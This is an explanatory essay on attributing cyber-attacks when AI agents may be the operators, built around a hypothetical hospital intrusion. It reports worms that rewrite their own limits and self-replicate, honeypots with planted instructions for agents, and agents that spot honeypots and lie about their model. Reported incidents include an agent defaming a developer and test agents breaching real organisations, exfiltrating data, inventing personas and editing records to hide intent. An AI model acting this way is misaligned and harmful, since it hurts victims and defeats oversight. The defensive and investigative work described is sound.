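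It is not settled whether all this makes attribution harder overall. Rid and Buchanan thought in 2014 that attribution was getting both easier, because detection was improving, and harder, because attackers were learning from published mistakes. Lohn lists the difficulty of quick or exact attribution among 48 features of cyber conflict that AI might change. He calls his assessments preliminary and expects AI to improve some aspects of the field and hinder others.

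Researchers also differ over how much weight to give behaviour. The guide gives more weight to an attacker's habits than to their tools. This made sense when a person had to relearn habits to change them, but the copycats DiMaggio describes had weakened the case for it before AI agents arrived. *Six Signals* recommends checking whether behaviour agrees with infrastructure and identities, which seems safer now but takes longer.

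Mandiant and American University also disagree about when to name an attacker. Mandiant warns against rash judgments but uses temporary labels because excessive caution can delay action. American University points out that policymakers may need more precision to build a legal case or convince allies. These positions are compatible when the only decision is which addresses to block, but much less so when it is whom to punish.

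An agent makes code, working hours and technique less informative, which is awkward for the official on the phone because the hospital's engineers can examine these themselves during the night. A match to a known server can still come quickly. But other companies, some of them abroad, hold the records of rental contracts, payments and model accounts, and at half past four the engineers may not know which companies to call.

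## When code does more than its author intended

Suppose the engineers in the hospital case find that whatever is using the maintenance key has also left copies of itself on two other servers. A program that copies itself from machine to machine is called a worm, and several worms have done things their authors apparently did not expect. Investigators therefore have to find out both who released the program and whether that person wanted what followed. A confession or a seized laptop may show who released it without showing whether they intended the harm.

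### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers. The worm broke in by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords. It contained no instructions to delete or damage anything, but it made so many copies of itself that some machines had no capacity left for other work.

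Morris had tried to prevent this by having the worm check whether a machine already had a copy and leave it alone if so, according to the appeal court's opinion in *U.S. v. Morris* (Newman, 1991). But administrators could have protected their machines by making them falsely answer "yes", so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

The effect of this rule depends on how often other copies arrive. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that one machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempted infections between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. If an infected machine had received all those attempts and answered "yes" each time, the rule would have added about 32 copies by 7:30 and, at that rate, about 720 in a week. Morris expected machines to clear out their copies by restarting every week or two. Weekly restarts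 would have worked if other copies had arrived only seven times a week, because the rule would then have added one copy between restarts.

Each copy also searched for more machines to infect, which raised the number of infection attempts on other machines. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue who studied a reconstruction of the source code, found that copies on a heavily loaded machine could fail to detect each other, so the safeguard was least reliable where it was most needed.

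On the first night, administrators mostly saw slow machines, unfamiliar files and strange log entries. At 2:38 a.m. Peter Yee at Berkeley warned a mailing list, "We are under attack." Five hours later, a machine at Purdue was too overloaded for Spafford to read the emails about the worm, so he took the overload for a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart. Many people also feared that the worm was secretly altering files while they worked to remove it.

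Morris tried to help by contacting a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who anonymously posted instructions at 3:34 a.m. for stopping the worm. But the worm had slowed the network so much that the message took well over 24 hours to spread.

Other people stopped the worm without knowing who had written it. Researchers at Berkeley had interim measures by 5 a.m. That evening, Purdue staff who had studied captured copies confirmed that creating a folder with a particular name prevented infection. Some sites received these fixes late because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves.

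Identifying Morris took about two days, and the technical traces pointed to the wrong places. He had released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide his connection to Cornell. The code also included a faulty instruction to contact a machine at Berkeley, possibly to cast suspicion on people there. The first reliable identification that Spafford records came from John Markoff, a New York Times reporter, who told him on the evening of 4 November that at least two independent sources had confirmed the name. Federal officials later told Spafford that they had statements from people Morris had spoken to, records of early versions running on Cornell computers, and copies of the code from his account.

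The code was better evidence of what Morris intended than of who he was. It concealed itself, had no mechanism to stop its spread and needed a complicated command to start, so Spafford thought an accidental release unlikely. He also thought that a programmer this able could easily have added destructive commands, so their absence suggested that immediate damage was not the aim. But the worm had room to transfer 20 files and used only three, and nobody could tell from the code whether its author had planned a more harmful version.

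The rule about every seventh copy could also be either a badly judged defence against false answers, as the court described it, or a deliberate way to overload machines. In 1991, Spafford still thought it possible that the author had meant to clog the Internet.

A Cornell commission looked for evidence outside the code, such as phone records, files and interviews with people who knew Morris, although he declined to be interviewed. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. According to a fuller copy of the article that comer (1989) posted online as *a nice summary of the Cornell report*, Morris probably intended the worm to spread widely, but the commission found no evidence that he intended it to replicate uncontrollably.

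The law in Morris's case punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he had intended the loss as well as the access. The court disagreed, partly because the 1984 version of the law had stated a mental requirement for both access and damage, while the 1986 version stated one only for access. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Morris wanted machines to crash. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

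Congress has since rewritten that provision, but the court's reasoning shows how the law can hold someone responsible for harm he did not intend.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed their speed while the control system showed normal operation, so the staff had reason to suspect faulty parts or poor maintenance. International inspectors noticed in early 2010 that Iran was replacing an unusual number of centrifuges, but didn't know why. A Belarusian security company found the worm that June while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. By September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

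Stuxnet's code revealed a lot about its target, because it attacked only a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motors running at speeds typical of uranium enrichment. The code also limited how many computers could be infected from one USB stick, and it was set to stop spreading after a date in 2012. These limits suggest that its developers did not want a worldwide outbreak, though they evidently accepted some spread on the way to its target.

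The code did not show who had written Stuxnet or why it had spread so far. In 2012 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built the worm and that a programming error had let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. Neither government has confirmed this. But Symantec found that each copy of the worm kept a list of the machines it had passed through, and the lists led back to five organisations in Iran, so it may have reached the wider world from those organisations rather than from Natanz.

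### NotPetya

With NotPetya, the dispute is about how far the attackers wanted the damage to go. On 27 June 2017 they released the malware through a tampered update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. Once inside a company, it spread automatically using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. Multinationals with offices in Ukraine, such as the shipping company Maersk, lost computers around the world. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts the total damage at over $10 billion.

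NotPetya's code was good evidence that the attackers were not mainly after money. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but the ID it gave each victim was random, so the attackers could not have used it to restore the files. The choice of M.E.Doc also made Ukraine the obvious target.

Governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in early 2018, but attributing the attack did not establish whether the attackers wanted to harm companies outside Ukraine. NotPetya mostly searched for machines on the victim's own network instead of across the whole internet, and it also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Both facts fit an attack on Ukraine that spread further than intended. Some argue that the attackers must have known that foreign companies used M.E.Doc, and may have wanted to punish firms for doing business in Ukraine. The code is consistent with either explanation, or with attackers who didn't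 care whether they harmed foreign companies. Choosing between these explanations would take evidence such as orders, internal messages or a witness.

### Mirai

Mirai shows that the author of a worm and the person who uses it can be different people. In 2016 it took over home routers, cameras and other devices, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to flood targets with traffic. On 21 October a Mirai attack disrupted Dyn, a company that helped computers find website addresses. Twitter, Netflix and many other services became unreachable for much of the day. This was less than three weeks before the American presidential election, and some commentators suspected Russia or another state.

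Three young Americans later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. But one of them had published the source code three weeks before the attack on Dyn, so anyone could have used it. Prosecutors did not charge the three with that attack. In December 2020 another person, who had been a minor in 2016, pleaded guilty to helping to carry it out. According to the US Justice Department, the attack was meant to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline.

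Investigators could tell from Mirai's code how it took over devices and what kinds of attack it could launch, but not whom an operator wanted to attack, because the operator sent the targets separately. The code also contained some Russian text, which was poor evidence of its authors' nationality. To learn that the Dyn outage was a side effect, investigators needed the commands, the other targets and eventually the person responsible.

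### When the program works out its own steps

Investigators could learn a lot by reading these programs because every copy followed instructions someone had written in advance. Guan and colleagues call this "encoded logic" and contrast it with "generated logic", in which a language model works out how to attack each machine as the worm spreads. To test whether a worm could work this way, they built one around an open-weight model and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, it gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

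Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that the worm found a restriction in its own source code and rewrote it without being prompted to, though it stayed within its isolated network. This is the most relevant result for attribution, because investigators who found an altered copy after a real attack might conclude that the developer had never included the restriction. Morris's rule about every seventh copy was also ambiguous evidence, but investigators could at least be sure that he had written it.

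An AI agent's program may reveal even less about its aim. It can be little more than a loop that sends text to a model and runs the commands the model returns, and nobody can read the model's parameters like a list of instructions. The prompt is usually the best written evidence of what a person wanted.

Sometimes the victim will have a copy of the agent's prompt. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested agents that broke into a machine and installed a model there, along with a copy of the agent's software and prompt. One of the open-weight models copied itself in 33% of attempts. An investigator who captured such a copy might be able to read the operator's request, which nobody could do with the Morris worm. A request to spread as widely as possible would be strong evidence of intent, but a request to finish a data transfer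 would not explain why the agent had broken into another company.

A prompt can also spread from one AI agent to another, and *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads this way with a success rate of 63%. Investigators can read the prompt much as they would read a worm's code, but different agents may respond to it in different ways, so its author may not have foreseen what a particular agent did.

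All of these were research demonstrations. In November 2025, Google described a real case, a program named PROMPTFLUX that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code and tried to copy itself to USB sticks and shared network drives. Google considered it experimental and said the version it had found did not show an ability to compromise a victim's device or network. Unlike Guan and colleagues' worm, PROMPTFLUX relied on a commercial model, so Google could cut off its access.

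There are good reasons to doubt that the laboratory results would hold on ordinary networks. TrustNet's security chief, Trevor Horwitz, told TechTarget (*Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*) that real company networks are messier and have security tools that make it harder for a worm to spread. Guan and colleagues' worm also did not try to hide, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

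Hardware is another obstacle. In tests that Anthropic published in October 2026, a large model copied a much smaller one onto all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but the large model ran on a separate server. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the tests did not show a small model spreading by itself. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP (*Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, 2026) that people using AI to improve their hacking were currently a bigger threat than AI systems going rogue.

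These doubts are about how soon such a worm might succeed outside a laboratory. If the hospital's engineers captured one, they would need to save its prompt and its record of earlier steps as well as its program. They should preferably do this on several machines, because the copies might have changed in different ways. They also could not count on a fix like Purdue's folder, which worked because every copy of the Morris worm made the same check. They could still isolate infected machines and cancel stolen credentials, since even a worm that generates its own attacks needs somewhere to run and a way to reach the next machine.

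## Telling an AI operator from a person at the keyboard

The hospital's engineers can read the intruder's commands and the time of each one, but they cannot see whether the commands come from a person typing, a prewritten script or an AI agent. Until they know which model provider to call, if there is one, their only evidence is the intruder's behaviour.

AI agents tend to leave certain signs. People and scripts can leave most of them too.

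| Sign | Why it suggests an agent | How a script could leave it | How a person could leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands a second or two apart | Models reply quickly | Scripts are often faster still | Pasting prepared commands |
| Days of activity without rest | Agents don't sleep | Any scheduled program does this | Several people working in shifts |
| Many attempts at once | An agent can run several commands together | Password-guessing tools work this way | One person starting several tools |
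| Failed steps replaced within seconds | The model reads the error and tries something else | A list of alternatives written in advance | An expert who has seen the error before |
| Code with tidy explanatory comments | Models often write code like this | The script's author used a chatbot | A careful programmer, or one with a chatbot |
| Invented facts, such as passwords that never existed | Models make up plausible details | Guessing from a list of common passwords | A mistake, a bluff or copied chatbot text |
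| Obeying text planted for a language model | The model takes the text for an instruction | Unlikely, unless the script runs whatever it finds | Curiosity |

Speed is much better evidence of an AI operator when the intruder also shows understanding. A script can act within a second but can't respond sensibly to a sentence its author did not expect, while a person who understands the sentence needs time to read it and type an answer. An intruder that responds both quickly and sensibly to such a sentence is probably using a language model.

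*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers ran an AI agent against a decoy server that required written explanations before it would release credentials. The server rejected one explanation regardless of its content, and nine seconds later the agent sent a new one of 62 words. A person typing 80 words a minute would have needed about 47 seconds. The agent's written answers arrived roughly three to nine seconds apart, so an investigator who looked only at the gaps between requests might have taken it for a person.

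### Bait for language models

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up for attackers to break into. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one built to catch AI agents. The researchers, from Palisade Research, timed their own test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Human testers needed several seconds. But most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed could help to distinguish agents from people but not from ordinary bots.

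To separate agents from scripts, the researchers planted instructions in the login message, some files and the output of common commands. In one "important message", they asked any language model to enter a meaningless command, `cat8193`. If the intruder entered it, the honeypot displayed a question about the intruder's original instructions. The researchers called an intruder a potential AI agent if it followed the planted text, and a confirmed one if it also responded quickly.

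In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts at ten internet addresses and identified eight potential agents. One of these had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another obeyed the planted text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had happened to comply. That inference looks weaker now that some agents are known to take several seconds per step.

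The study gives no error rates, because nobody knew what the eight intruders were. If the test wrongly flagged one attempt in a million, it would have produced about eight detections even if no agents had attacked. An ordinary script would hardly ever enter `cat8193` by accident, so some of the eight were probably agents, but a curious person could have typed it. The honeypot would also have missed any agent that ignored the planted text.

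Newer agents are harder to catch this way. In 2026 Pasquini and colleagues planted a similar message in 30 test attacks by five models, asking each agent to report which model it was. The agents sent something to the requested address 27 times but never gave their own names. During the attack, all of them identified the message as an attempt to manipulate them. In 12 of the 21 runs where the researchers could assess this fairly, the agent then called the server a honeypot or a trap. Even an empty reply suggests that something read the message, but a defender who plants such text now risks warning the attacker.

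### Recognising a model by its writing

The decoy servers in *Say Shibboleth* request the same information less conspicuously. They require any connecting program to state which model it uses, as if this were a normal part of the connection. In a comparison with the planted message, this method identified the agent's own model in 14 of 15 runs.

The main experiment used 15 models and seven kinds of attack. Agents often gave several names, many belonging to older models that are no longer available. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 41 names, some written in several ways. The researchers therefore ignored common false names and took the first plausible one, which was right in 84 to 90% of runs, depending on the server. When an agent gave no usable name, they compared short fragments of its writing with samples from each model. Writing alone identified the model 45%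 of the time on one server and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. Using writing only when no name was usable raised accuracy to between 90 and 92% on those two servers.

The researchers also told six models to lie about their names. The models gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identifying them by name fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying them by their writing fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%. The researchers suggest believing a name only if the defender has samples of that model's writing, which would have raised overall accuracy among the lying models to 79%. However, every false name in the test belonged to a model for which the researchers had no samples. An attacker could probably get around this defence by claiming to be a model for which the defender does have samples.

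A further test identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it. If a decoy server leaks a password and the intruder tries to log in with a shortened version, the defender can tell which harness shortened it. In 92% of runs, this and similar tests correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use. A shortened password is good evidence of an agent, because a person reading the same file in an ordinary terminal would see all of it. A complete password could come from either a person or an agent, since two of the four harnesses don't hide any part.

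None of these experiments included human attackers. The writing test always picks the model with the most similar samples, so it would name a model even if a person had typed every word. Its accuracy at telling Grok from Kimi therefore doesn't show how often it would mistake a person for either. An earlier classifier, Trace, has the same limitation. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right model family from commands on a honeypot in 98% of sessions, but it was choosing among seven models in a single scenario.

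The hospital's engineers could not use most of this unless someone had set up decoys beforehand. They could still look for a password that came back shortened, or for an unexpected error that the intruder understood too quickly.

### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Some accounts claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans or declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to investigate whether the agents had come up with this themselves.

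Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule. The standard instructions for Moltbook set a minimum of four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would disturb the pattern. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give a ratio above 1, although the average is four hours in both cases. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

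The study collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over 14 days. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed to calculate the ratio. Li classified 15.3% of those as autonomous (1,510 accounts, under 3% of all accounts) and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. Li also traced six popular themes to their earliest posts, and none of those posts came from an account with clearly regular timing.

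Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-influenced, so the main check on the method came from an unplanned shutdown, when a security breach took Moltbook offline and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that people had returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous in the three days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before their operators. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. Li also describes the shutdown as 44 hours long, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with extensive help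 from AI tools, and says that errors may remain.

Other research suggests that irregular timing is weak evidence of a person. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts on Moltbook had irregular timing but typically acted again in less than four minutes, which it interpreted as a sign of automation. It counted both comments and posts, while Li left out comments because agents may reply at any time. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account, eudaemon_0, that made 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the previous one. Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing a test meant to confirm that it was an AI.

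Timing also depends on the software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six agents that browse the web and found that the rhythm of their requests seemed to reflect each system's design and might change with the task or website. A threshold based on OpenClaw's four-hour schedule is therefore unlikely to work for an agent breaking into a hospital database, because the agent may act continuously until it succeeds or fails. Investigators would need examples of both people and agents doing similar work. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, did not compare agents with people and described this as its most important gap.

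Even a reliable measure of timing would not show what an operator had asked for. If someone told an agent to post threats every four hours, Li's method would classify the account as autonomous.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026).

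Shambaugh then examined the account's activity on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that an AI agent was acting autonomously at the time, but thought it was still unclear whether its operator had directed the attack. He also sorted the activity by time of day, and the pattern seemed to reflect when American users were awake, because the agent was often replying to them. An investigator could easily mistake such a pattern for the operator's own working hours.

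The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". In the statement, published on The Shamblog, the operator said they had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. They said they gave it very little guidance, often just "you respond, dont ask me". They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. The statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding denials suggest that the operator left out a "not".

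The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to "stand down" when it was right, but also not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh then gave odds for three explanations:

- **The agent acted autonomously (75%).** Nobody told it to write the attack or approved the post. The operator might have written the combative personality file, or the agent might have developed it through its own edits.
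- **The operator directed the attack (20%).** The operator asked for the post, or saw it coming and approved it.
- **A person pretended to be an AI agent (5%).** A person wrote the post or got it from a chatbot.

These odds imply a 95% chance that an agent wrote the post, but only a 75% chance that nobody told it to. The evidence that an agent wrote it is fairly strong. The account researched and published long posts faster than a person could have by hand, and their style differed from the operator's own writing. The posts also contained obviously made-up facts, but those alone would not have been enough to show that an agent wrote them. A human reporter was responsible for Ars Technica's article on the affair, which included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

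For the third explanation, Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University study, apparently Li's, as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, but said the meaning of the estimate was unclear. Li's figure was for accounts with at least five posts, and it indicated irregular timing, not people posing as bots.

It is much harder to tell whether the operator directed the attack. The agent apologised and made no other attacks, which doesn't fit an operator trying to cause trouble. The post also stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was supervising the agent. But the operator could have sent an instruction at any point during the 59 hours. They also left the agent running for six days after the post and never revealed who they were. Soon after the story spread, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. This could suggest a financial motive, although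 Shambaugh thought unrelated opportunists were more likely to be responsible.

Shambaugh's 75% seems a reasonable guess, but much of the support for it comes from the operator's own statement, and the operator had an obvious interest in denying responsibility. The operator posted the statement on the agent's blog, which showed control of the blog but not that the statement was true. There were no public records of the operator's messages to the agent, and the personality file could have been invented or altered. The security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the story in *Malicious AI* (2026), and a reader, Daniel Feenberg, commented that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He was right, although the activity record did make it unlikely that a person had typed everything.

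### Imitation in both directions

An operator can make an AI agent look like a person with little effort, by adding random delays, stopping it at night and telling it to make spelling mistakes. Agents may also learn to avoid honeypots, the decoy systems that defenders monitor for attackers. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed what to look for, compared with 19% without the list.

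People can imitate agents too. According to Li, journalists at 404 Media found that Moltbook's exposed database let people post as any agent. An intruder in the hospital's network could pose as an agent by pasting in text from a chatbot, running a script around the clock and deliberately obeying a planted instruction. Such a false flag might persuade officials to blame the customer's agent.

It's difficult for a person to imitate fast understanding without using a language model, so a 62-word answer sent nine seconds after an unexpected refusal is good evidence of a model somewhere in the operation. A slow reply, however, is only weak evidence that no model was involved.

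Even if the official found that a model had opened the databases, they would not know whether anyone had asked it to. Hugging Face recognised early in its July 2026 investigation that an agent was at work, but it could not see the agents' instructions, which were in OpenAI's test environment.

In the hospital case, the missing evidence would be the text the agent received before it used the maintenance key. A model provider may have a copy, but it could be incomplete. MJ Rathbun's operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

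## What AI providers' records can and cannot prove

The hospital's engineers trace the latest connections from the maintenance account to a server belonging to the customer with the AI agent. The customer confirms that its agent runs on a commercial model, and at a quarter to five the official calls the model's provider to find out whether anybody told the agent to open the databases. The customer's logs might answer that, but the customer has a reason to look innocent, and an intruder on its server could have changed them. The provider's records would be a check on both the customer and an intruder, if the provider can find the right session, still has the records and is free to share them.

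### What each record establishes

A customer's software usually sends an API key with each request, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The provider can group the requests from one task into a session. A session may include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompts and the material the agent read. It also includes the model's tool calls, which are requests to run a command or open a page. Many models write reasoning text, or a "chain of thought", before they act.

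| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who opened the account and who pays for it | Whether that person was using it |
| API key | Which account the software used | Whether someone had copied the key |
| User prompts | What the user asked for | Whether the user lied about the purpose |
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions and limits | Whether the agent followed them |
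| Material the agent read | Whether it contained planted instructions | Who wrote them, and why |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent tried to do and what came back | Effects that the agent never saw |
| Reasoning text | How the model described its situation and plans | Whether that description explains what it did |
| Model version, settings and safeguards | Which model ran, and with what protections | Whether it would do the same again |
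| Test-run identifier | Which of a company's own tests the session belonged to | Whether the testers foresaw the behaviour |

Even a complete prompt can mislead. An investigator who read only one session from GTG-1002 could have mistaken the espionage for the defensive testing its operators claimed to be doing.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that providers keep complete inputs and outputs for both the model and the software around it. Its example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories described what happened but not how the model had handled the instructions. To find that out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the outputs. Investigating the planted support ticket in the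 hospital case would require much the same records.

The paper also recommends recording how an agent got access to each tool, such as by using the user's or developer's credentials or by opening its own account. In the hospital case, this record would show whether the customer gave the agent the maintenance key or the agent found it.

### From the victim's log to a provider's session

The victim and the provider record different parts of the same activity. The model sends a tool call to the customer's software, the software runs the command, and the victim's database logs a connection from the customer's server. The provider's address may not appear in that log, so investigators have to trace the server's address to the customer, the customer's API key to an account, and the account to its sessions.

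If the engineers know only when the commands arrived, the provider can look for a session whose tool calls have the same timing. Suppose a typical session makes a tool call every ten seconds. An unrelated session then has about a one in five chance of making a call within a second of any given command, and about a one in ten million chance of matching ten separate commands. A match found by searching a million sessions would therefore probably be real. But if the victim's clock might be wrong by up to half a minute, the provider has to try about sixty time shifts and should expect about six matches by chance.

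The text of the commands is much better evidence. If the same unusual query appears in the database log and in a tool call, and the database's error message appears in the agent's next input, the query almost certainly came from that agent. The provider can also search the session for the maintenance key. The place where the key first appears would show whether it came from the customer's prompt, a configuration file or the ticket. The engineers should cancel the key before sending it to another company.

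The search is harder for a victim who doesn't know whose agent was responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package during a test. The model used an address from a free email provider to register an account on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. A security company's scanner installed the package, which sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up. The company could have traced the theft to the package and then to the PyPI account, but neither would have shown that Anthropic's model was responsible. Anthropic made the connection by reading its own transcripts.

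### Why the right record may be missing

If a thief has copied the API key, the matching session will lead investigators to the key's owner instead, although unfamiliar login addresses or a sudden change in use may reveal the theft. The account may also belong to a reseller or to a company that has built its own product on the model. The provider then knows its business customer but may not know who typed the prompt, so investigators have to make a second request to that customer.

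The provider may also have deleted the record. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which they stored nothing by default unless the law required it. Companies revise these policies, so an investigator needs to know which terms applied to the account on the day of the incident.

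Keeping logs for thirty days is enough if the engineers call the provider the same night, but not if the victim takes months to notice. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can make purchases or financial decisions, and limiting who qualifies for zero retention. But complete logs put privacy at risk. The log of the hospital's agent, for example, might contain patient records, which would give thieves another copy to steal.

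With an open-weight model, there may be no provider to call. A hosting company could know who rented the machine but have no record of the prompts, and an operator with their own hardware can delete all the records.

Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. When Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, Anthropic had written the prompts, but a security firm, Irregular, had supplied the environment. Anthropic's transcripts could show what the models did, but fully explaining why they could reach the internet also required Irregular's account of the setup. Irregular was still investigating when Anthropic published its findings, according to O'Neill and Ghaffary in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

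Privacy law and contracts may prevent a provider from handing over a customer's prompts without a court order. The official can still ask the provider to preserve the records at once, check whether any session contains the key, and suspend that session if the provider's terms allow. The provider could do all of this without showing anyone a prompt. If the provider finds nothing, the official has learned little, because the intruder may have used another company's model or an account with no stored records.

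### When operators knew, and when victims heard

Three cases from 2026 suggest that finding the right record can take much less time than deciding to look for it. In the table, "operator" means the organisation that was running the agent.

| Case | Date of event | Operator knew | Victim told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July for two; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |
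| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub heard before the institute published its report |

About three months passed after the earliest incident before anyone looked. Anthropic then began a review and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

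In the Medicare case, the operator took much longer to tell the victim about the breach after finding it. An internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed the agency 29 days later. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw it there about 36 hours later. On 14 September, they began checking whether the flaw was real.

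Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to 10 September in Australian time. In either time zone alone, the gap is 83 days. The error is harmless in a news story, but a provider that confused the two time zones while looking for a session would search ten hours too early or too late.

In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. OpenAI's record of the agent's task was valuable because Services Australia could not have learned from its own server that the agent was supposed to be researching spending. The statement about patient records was weaker evidence because it depended on OpenAI having a complete transcript, so Services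 Australia needed to check it against the server's logs. OpenAI had offered supporting evidence, but Services Australia first asked for details on 22 September, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The third case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

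In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An investigator who saw only the edited version on GitHub could easily have missed what the agent had been trying to do, but AISI had the records of the runs themselves. The volunteer refused the code without seeing those records, so victims can sometimes stop an attack before they know who or what is behind it.

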